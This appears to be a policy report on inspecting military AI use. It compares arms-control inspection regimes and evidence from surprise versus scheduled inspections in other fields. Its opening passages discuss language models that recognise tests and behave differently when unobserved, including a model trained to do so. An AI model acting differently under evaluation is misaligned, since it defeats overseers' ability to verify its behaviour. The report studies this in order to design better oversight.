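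A gap does not prove that the model recognised the tests, because the real cases may have had blurred images or confusing requests that the tests lacked. Rebuilt cases help because they keep those difficulties. A small gap is not conclusive either, since the model might also treat its daily work as a test and change its behaviour only when convinced that no one is checking. The result also applies to only one version of the model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. The result of this comparison would therefore lapse at every model update.

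Inspectors with access to a model's internal activity could try adjusting it so that the model behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which this worked on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access. If the model runs in the cloud, inspectors would have to get that access from the supplier. The method is also unproven as an inspection tool, because the researchers in the experiment knew what the hidden behaviour was.

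### Which military systems are affected

The problem affects general-purpose language models, including those that summarise intelligence, draft plans, recommend targets or carry out tasks as agents. They take instructions in ordinary language, and their training data may include a lot of writing about AI tests.

Test recognition is mostly not a concern for narrow image classifiers, such as a program that labels vehicles in drone footage. Such a program receives an image and returns a label, with no instructions to interpret and no other behaviour to switch to. This is an inference from how the programs work, since none of the studies above tested a military system. The nearest evidence comes from Nayan and colleagues, who found that language models with two billion parameters or fewer, small by current standards, recognised tests little better than chance.

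Classifiers can still do better in tests than in service for other reasons. The test images may be clearer than those from the battlefield, or the contractor may have trained the classifier on the test images. Engineers can also write software that detects a test, as Volkswagen's engineers did so that its diesel cars would pass emissions tests. Inspectors would look for signs of this in the code and the training data.

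Many military systems combine both kinds of AI. A classifier might pick out vehicles, for example, while a language model turns the results into a recommendation. Inspectors could test the classifier with fresh images as usual and keep the slower comparison with real records for the language model. They could plan this before they arrive only if the inventory recorded which systems contain a language model.

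## Inspecting secret sites: methods from arms control

Inspectors at a secret military site could see secrets unrelated to their inspection, so the host needs time to hide them. The host could also use that time to remove evidence of a violation. Arms control treaties have handled this problem for half a century, mostly by giving hosts enough notice to hide secrets but not enough to undo a violation. With AI, even short notice can be enough to undo a violation, because an administrator can switch a disabled safeguard back on in minutes.

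| Inspection | Notice | Yearly limit | What inspectors could see | How the host protected secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice random inspection of nuclear fuel plants | Often a day or less, instead of the usual week | Agreed for each plant | Nuclear material and the records of it | Inspectors keep to agreed areas and read the most sensitive papers on site |
| Complementary access under the nuclear Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site | None | Any building on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere | Managed access |
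| INF Treaty, short-notice visits | 16 hours before arrival in the country | 20, later 15, then 10 | Declared missile bases and support sites | Inspectors could look only into spaces big enough for a banned missile |
| INF Treaty, resident inspectors | None, because they lived at the gate | None | Large vehicles leaving one factory | Inspectors stayed outside the factory |
| New START | 32 hours before arrival in the country | 18 | The number of warheads on a missile they chose | Covers over the warheads |
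| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | None | Any site, declared or not | Managed access |

### Two hours to cover a centrifuge

Inspections of uranium enrichment plants are the clearest example of how a notice period can work. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb if someone connects the pipes differently, and their design is a closely guarded secret. In 1983 a group of countries with centrifuge plants agreed that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could ask to enter the centrifuge halls without warning a limited number of times a year. The operator has to let them in within two hours, which is long enough to cover sensitive equipment but far too short to rearrange the pipes and remove the traces.

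Inspectors use a different method at fuel plants. The IAEA's standard agreement lets them make some routine visits unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. But material moves through a plant every day, and a few visits a year would miss most of it. The operator therefore records each delivery in a sealed electronic mailbox before knowing whether inspectors will come, and keeps the items on site for an agreed period. Inspectors who come open the mailbox and compare the entries with the items on site. If a random sample of entries is accurate, they can have some confidence in the rest.

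Software at a military headquarters could record the AI system's model version and active safeguards in a sealed log every hour. Inspectors arriving on a random day would compare the latest entry with the running system. An administrator who had switched off a safeguard would have to either record that or make a false entry, which inspectors might check within the hour.

None of these methods helps at a site that inspectors never enter, as the IAEA discovered in Iraq. Before 1991 its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was there. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings there, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers under a United Nations resolution uncovered the programme. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots while inspectors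 photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was largely a response to this failure. More than 140 states have brought it into force. It gives inspectors "complementary access" to places where they have no declared material to count, so they can look for signs of undeclared work. The protocol sets no yearly quota for these visits, but the IAEA may not use them to mechanically check everything a state reports.

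The protocol still depends on the state's consent. Iran had applied it voluntarily but stopped in 2021. States with nuclear weapons also accept much less scrutiny than others. The American version lets the government exclude activities of direct national security significance, much as the EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems.

### Counting warheads under covers

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect military sites. Inspectors announced when they would land but named the base only after landing, and the host then had nine hours to take them there. This kept the destination secret while giving the host time to arrange escorts. A ministry could use the same method for AI by telling all its units that inspectors will visit one of them this week, without saying which.

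The resident inspectors outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk did not need surprise visits, because they watched the gate all the time. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factory. Even with these limits, the two sides disagreed about how the X-ray machine should operate and what it might reveal, so in March 1990 the Soviets sent several missiles out without an X-ray. AI inspectors would likewise need to agree with the host in advance on what their software can read.

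Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, had a neater way of protecting secrets. When inspectors reached a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host opened it. Covers hid the warheads' design but let the inspectors count them.

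Up to ten of the 18 yearly inspections could examine deployed weapons. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than the host declared, ten random picks would have had a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. A single pick would have had only a 10 per cent chance, but the host had to declare its warhead counts before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. The commander of a headquarters with 30 AI deployments could likewise list the version and settings of each before inspectors chose which to open.

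The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### A right that no state has used

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the widest right of inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends a team that includes nobody from either country.

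The convention is much less strict about time. According to the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host learns which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the team lands. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundary, the host can delay entry until 108 hours after the landing. The host could therefore have five days between first notice and first access. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, and the longest timetable in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* ends eight days after the team lands.

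To limit what the host can do before the inspectors reach the site, it must start recording the vehicles that leave no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land. Inspectors take over the recording when they reach the perimeter, where they can also take air and soil samples. These precautions suit chemicals, which come in drums and leave traces, but they would be nearly useless for software. Someone could send a model over the network, or walk out with it on a drive in a pocket, since the inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

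Once inside, inspectors work under managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. It may also offer "random selective access", in which inspectors enter a limited number of buildings of their choice. If they can enter 10 of 50 buildings and only one contains evidence of a violation, they have a 20 per cent chance of entering it. If five contain evidence, the chance of entering at least one of them is 69 per cent.

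If the host covers or otherwise withholds an item, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

These rules have not been tested in a real challenge inspection, as no member had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it without asking for an inspection. OPCW staff may not start an investigation on their own initiative, as OPCW (2025) reminded member states that October. The organisation's executive council can also block a challenge inspection by a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization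 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

States have preferred less confrontational methods, such as asking the OPCW for special missions in countries including Syria, Ukraine and Britain. Routine inspections are also common. The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,500 between 1997 and June 2014 and described them as cooperative. This record strengthens the case for AI inspections that can take place without an accusation.

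It is also hard to stay ready for challenge inspections when nobody requests them. By the end of May 2025, 51 OPCW members had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies a team could use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The OPCW trains for challenge inspections every year, but a team waiting for a visa could lose much of the advantage of giving only 12 hours' notice. Funding has also become a problem. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reported in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

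### Managed access for software

Some of the convention's protections would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection. Logging off the computers makes sense when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but AI inspectors would need to examine those computers.

The convention's rule on samples is a better model. The host may insist that the inspectors' equipment report only whether a sample contains a listed chemical or its residue, which keeps the plant's other products secret. Inspectors of AI could run a program on the classified network that reports only whether the model file matches the approved version and which safeguards are on, without showing them the targets. The host would need to check beforehand that the program leaked nothing, and the inspectors would need to confirm that the host had not altered it afterwards.

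Some checks, such as whether officers examined the evidence before approving a target, require people to read records. The host could replace informants' names with codes and blur locations, but only after the inspectors had drawn their sample. One inspector with a higher clearance could then compare a few of the edited records with the originals.

If inspectors secure the logs and settings first, they can give the host two hours to cover maps and names without also giving it time to hide a violation. A unit that keeps no tamper-proof logs would have to admit inspectors at once, or they could not verify its past settings.

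### What 33 treaties have in common

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre published an analysis of patterns across 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It had three main findings.

They found that two-party treaties almost always rely on the parties' own inspectors, whereas in treaties with many members, 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms (about 18 of 38) use inspectors from an international institution. They see this as strong precedent for an international AI inspectorate, though the share is slightly less than half.

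Satellites and other national intelligence methods appear mostly in treaties between two states. All ten clauses against interfering with these methods, and all seven bans on hiding things from them, are in such treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty among more states should also protect these methods, which would be new.

They also found that institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other do. The IAEA, for instance, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. They conclude from this that an AI treaty should prioritise continuous monitoring. A new organisation would monitor electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and data that companies volunteer. On-site inspections would be a secondary measure, used in response to an anomaly or a member's request, or as routine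 visits to the largest facilities.

The analysis came out of a two-day research event. It counts the mechanisms that negotiators wrote into treaties but does not measure whether they caught anyone. Challenge inspections, for example, have been in force for decades without being used. The treaties are also not independent examples, because negotiators often copied earlier texts.

Putting monitoring first makes sense for rules about large training runs, which use a lot of electricity for weeks. It suits military use of AI less well. A power meter might show that a base is running a large model, but not that an officer is using it to choose targets. If inspectors came only after sensors picked up an anomaly, they would miss any violation the sensors could not detect, so they should make some visits at random.

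### Permanent inspectors inside AI companies

Two recent designs would go further by keeping inspectors at AI facilities all the time. AI Frontiers' commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could walk around laboratories and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Their access would be read-only.

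The inspections are meant to enforce a joint slowdown in AI development, including limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Inspectors would look first at the jobs using the most computing power and ask what they were for. AI agents would help them search the enormous volume of messages and logs. According to the commentary, none of this needs new technology, since companies already record most of the information for their own purposes.

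The other design is older and more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people at every mental task. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

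Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared site. Inspectors, cameras and power sensors would monitor these sites continuously. If inspectors could not establish that the chips were being used within the rules, the owner would have to switch them off.

The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive facilities such as military sites. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring, and acknowledge that different rules for them could look unfair. A government could also exploit the exception by moving a forbidden project onto a base.

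The draft treaty's challenge inspections are faster than those for chemical weapons. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search people as well as vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection would need the executive council's unanimous approval, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state needs the votes of three-quarters of the council to block an inspection. Scher and colleagues would let both powers keep gathering their own intelligence, which might expose a violation but would not give inspectors access to the site.

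### Espionage, copies and hidden projects

The most obvious objection to whole-lab inspection is that it would let a rival's spies into the building. AI Frontiers replies that they are effectively there already, because employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and governments can bribe staff or hack the networks. This may be true of research ideas, but an inspector could lawfully read nearly everything, while a spy has to steal one file at a time and may get caught. The argument is also weak for laboratories that do classified work, where security is usually much stricter.

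Scher and colleagues accept leaks as a drawback of their treaty and try to limit them. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and the host would log what they looked at. Baker and colleagues would reduce human access further by installing monitors that use the traffic between chips to check the declared work without revealing its contents. AI Frontiers prefers human inspectors because these monitors remain unproven against a determined state.

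AI models are harder to control than missiles. Inspectors can watch a country destroy a missile, but a country that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can recall models that developers have already released. By their count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded the treaty's training limit by mid-2025. They argue that inspectors could still prevent major improvements to those models, because retraining needs many chips. That would do little to limit military use of the existing models, since running a copy takes few chips.

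Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise the related problem of dual use. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The draft treaty limits the amount of computing, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, so it mostly avoids judging purposes. Whole-lab inspectors would judge purposes directly by reading the work logs. They could distinguish a medical project from a hacking tool this way, but an image-recognition model for finding earthquake survivors may differ little from one for finding soldiers, so they would have to trace such a model to its users.

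Both designs would look for hidden projects by tracing chips from the factory and checking satellite images and electricity records. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think it would be hard to find one with fewer than 100. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe several ways to hide a data centre, such as building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or placing it inside a power station. They suggest regular interviews with staff, partly because a government could stop a whistleblower from contacting inspectors but would find it harder to cancel an interview that everyone expected.

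Better training methods would make small sites more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do after two years what had previously taken 144. They therefore propose banning much of the research into such methods. The ban would be very hard to enforce and would stop a lot of useful work, but they think the danger justifies it. Inspections meant only to check how armed forces use AI would not need such a ban.

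### A country inspecting its own forces

A government inspecting its own forces can avoid much of the espionage problem, because it can choose citizens as inspectors and give them security clearances. But a clearance alone does not give access to the most sensitive projects in the United States, which are in special access programmes that admit only people whom officials have approved for that programme. If inspectors had to seek approval after the random draw, the request would reveal the planned visit, and officials could delay it.

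The ministry should therefore approve inspectors for every programme in the inventory before any draw takes place. A single team with access to all of them would be a valuable target for foreign spies. If there were 40 such programmes, four teams could cover ten each, so one disloyal inspector would expose only a quarter of them. Each programme would still have the same chance of a visit.

Evidence can stay at the site. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its premises if inspectors can return to examine it. A headquarters could likewise store copied logs in a safe that both sides have sealed. The inspectors would leave with only their findings, and the unit could not alter the evidence without breaking a seal.

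Contractors' sites also raise a legal problem. American rules for challenge inspections under the chemical convention require the owner's consent or, failing that, a criminal search warrant, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If a site were chosen at random, the judge would have no grounds for suspicion, as in the EU, so the ministry should obtain consent in the contract. American law also lets the president refuse a chemical inspection that might threaten national security. A similar power over domestic AI inspections would need limits, or the government might use it to block any awkward inspection.

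Inspectors should send the sealed report to the minister and to cleared legislators on the same day, so that the minister cannot have it rewritten first. The United States offers some precedent for telling legislators about very secret work. For its most restricted programmes, the Pentagon can limit its reporting to the leading members of the congressional defence committees. Legislators who receive the inspection report would need at least one cleared technical adviser, since few of them could judge whether a change to a model's safeguards was serious.

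Inspectors also need to be independent of the chain of command. An officer whose next promotion depends on the inspected service will find it hard to fail a project the service favours. This is the main weakness of the armed forces' own no-notice inspections, although those inspectors know the units well. A civilian head of the inspectorate, with a fixed term and a separate budget, would be freer to fail such projects.

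Legal protection may not be enough to stop inspectors from being dismissed. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. An inspectorate that answered to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does, would be safer from dismissal by the president. But it would probably have more trouble getting into operational sites, so legislators would have to give it an explicit right of entry.

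### Paying and keeping inspectors

Recruiting AI experts may be harder than getting them security clearances. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Most American civil servants earn less than $200,000. Clearances shrink the pool further, because they generally require citizenship and many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign.

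A small inspectorate could afford to pay more. Raising the salaries of 20 experts from $200,000 to $500,000 would cost $6 million a year, which is small compared with the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's first Pentagon award. The ministry would need an exemption from ordinary pay rules, and legislators might object to inspectors earning more than generals. A team of five might need only one expert in machine learning. A good systems administrator can compare model versions and settings, and a former targeting officer may be better than a machine-learning expert at judging whether staff really checked a recommendation.

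Keeping experienced staff is also difficult. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years, which brings in new people but makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and it reports a noticeable improvement. AI inspectors' technical knowledge would go out of date faster, since the systems change every 6 to 24 months, so the case for employing some of them for only two or three years is stronger. Many would come from AI companies and return to them. The inspectorate should keep them from inspecting their former employer and its direct competitors, and make them wait before joining any company they have inspected.

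## How unannounced inspections compare with scheduled audits

Studies from other fields suggest that unannounced inspections find more of the violations that people can correct quickly. Scheduled audits are better for questions that take weeks of work and need the host's help. Advance notice matters much less when the evidence is hard to change, as with a finished road or a bank's payment records. Apart from simulated audits, nobody seems to have run a comparable study on AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

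### What each kind of visit does well

An auditor who books a visit three months ahead can read the documents first, bring the right specialists, and make sure the engineer who wrote a safety classifier will be there. Inspectors who arrive unannounced may find that the engineer is on leave. The FDA, the US drug regulator, usually inspects American factories without warning, but it announces inspections in some programmes so that the right records and staff are available.

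Unannounced inspections are also more likely to fail. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes an FDA trial of unannounced inspections in India, where investigators found that one factory had gone out of business and another was not ready for them. Inspectors of a military unit could likewise arrive to find it away on an exercise.

It is less clear which kind takes more time and money. With unannounced inspections, the inspectorate pays for wasted trips, but the host saves the time it would have spent preparing. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) noted that politicians and regulators expect unannounced visits to give a clearer view of risks and reduce the burden on the inspected. Danish doctors had complained that preparing for scheduled hospital inspections took time away from patients.

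### Restaurants that knew the inspector was coming

Many casinos and shopping malls in Las Vegas contain several restaurants, and a health inspector often checks more than one in a single visit. The first restaurant gets no warning, but word can reach the others before the inspector does. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later in a visit. When inspected first, restaurants received 21 per cent more demerits and 31 per cent more citations for critical violations, the kind most directly related to illness or injury. The difference was concentrated in violations that staff could fix quickly.

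The main weakness is that inspectors chose which restaurant to inspect first, so they may have started where they expected trouble. Makofske tested for this and for inspector fatigue, and neither seems to explain the result. The earlier *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) found a smaller difference in Los Angeles, where surprise inspections detected 7.75 per cent more violations. That figure is probably too low, because the Los Angeles data did not record which restaurant was inspected first on a shared visit.

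*Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024), a third study, covers longer notice. During the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call, at times agreed in advance. Most other kitchens still had surprise visits. The study compared 505 establishments that had video inspections with 9,663 that did not. Because an inspector might see less on a video call, the study first looked at five violations that staff had to test for on camera, with a thermometer or chemical strips. Video inspections found 53 per cent fewer of these.

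When inspectors resumed surprise visits to the same kitchens, they found 28 per cent more violations of all kinds than before the video calls began. This suggests that kitchen staff had become less careful once they knew when inspectors would look. The unusual strain on hospitals and nursing homes at the time may also have caused some of the increase.

The Arizona result is a warning to anyone who plans to audit AI mainly through remote connections at agreed times. The percentages probably won't carry over to AI, since restaurant inspectors have long lists of specific violations and decades of practice in spotting them. But the Las Vegas problem could easily recur at a military base with several AI deployments. If inspectors draw three of them, they should order staff at all three to preserve the logs as soon as they arrive, because the first visit will alert the other two.

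### Hospitals with and without a reason to prepare

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), a nationwide randomised trial, found no significant difference between surprise and announced inspections in how well hospitals met accreditation standards. The researchers gave 23 Danish public hospitals a date for a meeting with inspectors, so all of them expected an inspection in the two days before it. Inspectors came to 11 hospitals when expected and to the other 12 about three months early. They made 16,202 measurements of compliance with the standards, and hospitals failed 4.0 per cent of them on surprise visits and 3.5 per cent on announced ones. After statistical adjustment the difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

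The trial is weak evidence that advance notice is harmless, because hospitals that expected inspectors had little reason to prepare. The results could not affect a hospital's accreditation, and the public would not see them.

The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests. The researchers designed it to detect a doubling of failures, from 5 to 10 per cent, but measurements from the same hospital were much more alike than they had assumed, so each one added less information. The margin of error allows for up to 2.5 percentage points more failures on surprise visits, about 70 per cent more than on announced ones. An increase of 21 per cent, as in Las Vegas, would have been about 0.7 points, close to what the Danish inspectors found.

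The first inspections of military AI may well be voluntary pilots without penalties, like the Danish trial. If such a pilot found no difference between announced and surprise visits, the ministry should not conclude that advance notice would be harmless once a contractor could lose its contract over a bad result.

Some countries have adopted unannounced or short-notice hospital inspections without waiting for better evidence. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has inspected them unannounced since 2006. Australia now requires short-notice assessments of all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. The paper also notes that the Danish trial did not examine how surprise visits affect a hospital's safety culture.

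A study led by Michael Barnett compared older patients admitted to 1,984 American hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of those admitted during an inspection, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the other weeks. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death in every 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points. The death rate returned to its usual level after the inspectors left. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers could not tell which changes in behaviour had caused the fall.

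Staff know about even an unannounced inspection from the first hour, so inspectors may see a hospital performing slightly better than usual. Inspectors of AI systems could avoid much of this problem by sampling log entries made before they arrived. The hospital study also gives little reason to think that one visit will change habits for long.

### Pollution on unwatched days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air-quality monitors run only one day in six to save money, and it has published the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to estimate pollution near these monitors every day. Pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, and over 7 per cent lower when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit. There was no such difference near monitors that ran every day, and the difference disappeared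 when a monitor was retired.

Local governments may have played a part. On monitored days, they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. The study cannot identify which factories cut their emissions, and the satellite measures pollution only indirectly, once each morning.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a larger difference. Fine-particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher when monitors scheduled to run one day in three were off, and about 4 per cent higher when monitors that should run daily were off. The published calendar cannot explain the second gap. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) offers one possible reason, having found signs in at least 14 metropolitan areas that monitors tended to stop working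 when the local government expected bad air.

The inspector general found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site, and air quality was worse on unmonitored days at only about 36 per cent of the intermittent monitors. It still recommended that the EPA give the calendar only to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and regularly compare the monitors' readings with other measurements. The EPA agreed.

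An AI inspectorate would be less likely to notice such a pattern, because no satellite can show what a classified model does between inspections. The nearest substitute, a log that the unit cannot alter, should cost much less than continuous air monitoring. Running an air monitor every day instead of every sixth day roughly doubled its yearly cost, from $21,000 to $41,000, because people had to collect and analyse the filters. Software can record an AI system's settings automatically.

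### Drug factories in India and China

Foreign drug factories used to receive up to 12 weeks' notice of an FDA inspection, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Some may have used that time to falsify records. Chemjobber (2019), a blog about the chemical industry, quotes the journalist Katherine Eban's account of one of the FDA's first surprise inspections in India, in January 2014. The investigators had planned to arrive on a Monday but went on the Sunday because they feared the factory had heard about the visit. They expected a quiet laboratory but found dozens of workers backdating documents. One case from a book about fraud cannot show how common the practice was.

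In March 2022, the FDA began a trial to compare the findings, time and cost of a planned 250 or so unannounced and 250 announced inspections in India and China. By May 2024 it had started 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced. GAO reported that the final evaluation was still several years away. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, later put the trial at about 62 per cent complete.

The FDA counts a visit as unannounced if the factory gets 72 hours' notice or less, so the trial will partly measure the effect of short notice. Three days may be too little to rebuild a production line, but it would be more than enough to restore an AI system's approved settings.

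The FDA has expanded unannounced inspections without waiting for the results. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by Miller and Zeta, two FDA officials, reports that the share of the India office's inspections that were unannounced rose from 47 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year to 87 per cent in the first part of 2026. In the China office it rose from 19 to 61 per cent. These figures do not show whether the FDA found more problems. If almost every inspection becomes unannounced, it will also be harder to find announced ones for comparison.

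Unannounced inspections may cost more than scheduled ones. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced inspection in the trial, whereas most earlier inspections needed one. The agency was already short of staff, and in 2023 it carried out 36 per cent fewer drug inspections than in 2019. RAPS describes a study led by the economist Emily Cuddy which found that factories complied less well the longer they had gone without an inspection. Factories that inspectors rarely visit may differ in other ways, but if longer gaps cause worse compliance, switching to surprise visits could do more harm than good if it halved the number of inspections. A defence ministry should therefore compare surprise and scheduled visits at equal cost, for example 20 surprise visits against 30 scheduled ones.

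### Choosing at random

The best evidence on random selection, as distinct from lack of notice, comes from workplace safety in California, where the state chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

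The study compares inspection with no inspection, so it cannot isolate the effect of surprise. It also measures only what happens at a workplace after a visit, so it would miss any deterrent effect on workplaces that feared one. American law makes it a crime to warn an employer of a workplace safety inspection without permission, and a law on AI inspections could include the same rule.

Random selection also produced data that could improve later inspections. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same three researchers, studied a federal programme that had assigned some inspections by chance. It estimated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many serious injuries by visiting the workplaces where it expected inspections to help most. Those workplaces would have been much harder to identify without a random sample. An AI inspectorate whose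 first risk scores are guesses has the same reason to keep some visits random.

In 2003, Brazil began using a public lottery to choose municipalities for anti-corruption audits. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, compares municipalities that auditors had visited before with those drawn for the first time. They report that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action against officials 20 per cent more likely. Most of the reduction seems to come from fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties. The results cover only corruption that auditors could find in the records, so mayors who had learned to hide it better would look more honest.

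Brazilian towns could learn in advance that auditors were coming, because anyone could watch the lottery that selected them. This warning did limited damage to the audits. The auditors were tracing federal money through records that banks, suppliers and ministries already held, and a town could not rewrite all of those in a few days.

In 2009 the Brazilian government told a group of municipalities that it would audit a quarter of them within a year, about five times the usual rate. Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig found that irregularities in purchasing fell, but that the quality of health services did not improve. The threat of an audit changed behaviour in purchasing, where rule-breakers could expect specific penalties, before any auditor arrived. Inspectorates hope for this effect when they announce their inspection rate in advance. For AI, an announced rate is more likely to deter someone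 from disabling a safeguard than to make officers think harder about each of the system's recommendations.

A scheduled audit can work as well as a random one if the evidence lasts. In an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, Benjamin Olken told some villages that government auditors would definitely come, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate what they had cost. Missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points in the villages that expected an audit. A village cannot put stolen gravel back into a finished road just before an audit. Training data and sealed logs also preserve the evidence, so a scheduled audit would be enough to check them.

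### When inspectors' judgement did better

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is the strongest evidence against relying on random visits alone. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator, which increased inspections at a randomly chosen half of about 960 factories. Their paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), reports that these factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But their average emissions did not fall significantly.

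The extra visits mostly found moderate violations, which the regulator seldom punished. It reserved costly penalties, such as closing a factory, for the worst polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit. Inspectors already knew roughly where these factories were and visited them when they could choose where to go. The researchers estimated that an extra, randomly assigned inspection cost a factory about half as much in penalties and clean-up as an ordinary one.

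Inspectors of AI would start with much less knowledge than Gujarat's officials, who had years of experience with the same factories and could also use smoke and complaints as a guide. Nobody has similar experience of which military units misuse language models, so letting inspectors choose whom to visit would help less at first and more after several years of findings. Extra visits in Gujarat also failed partly because the regulator did not punish the violations that inspectors found, and random AI inspections would fail too if violations went unpunished.

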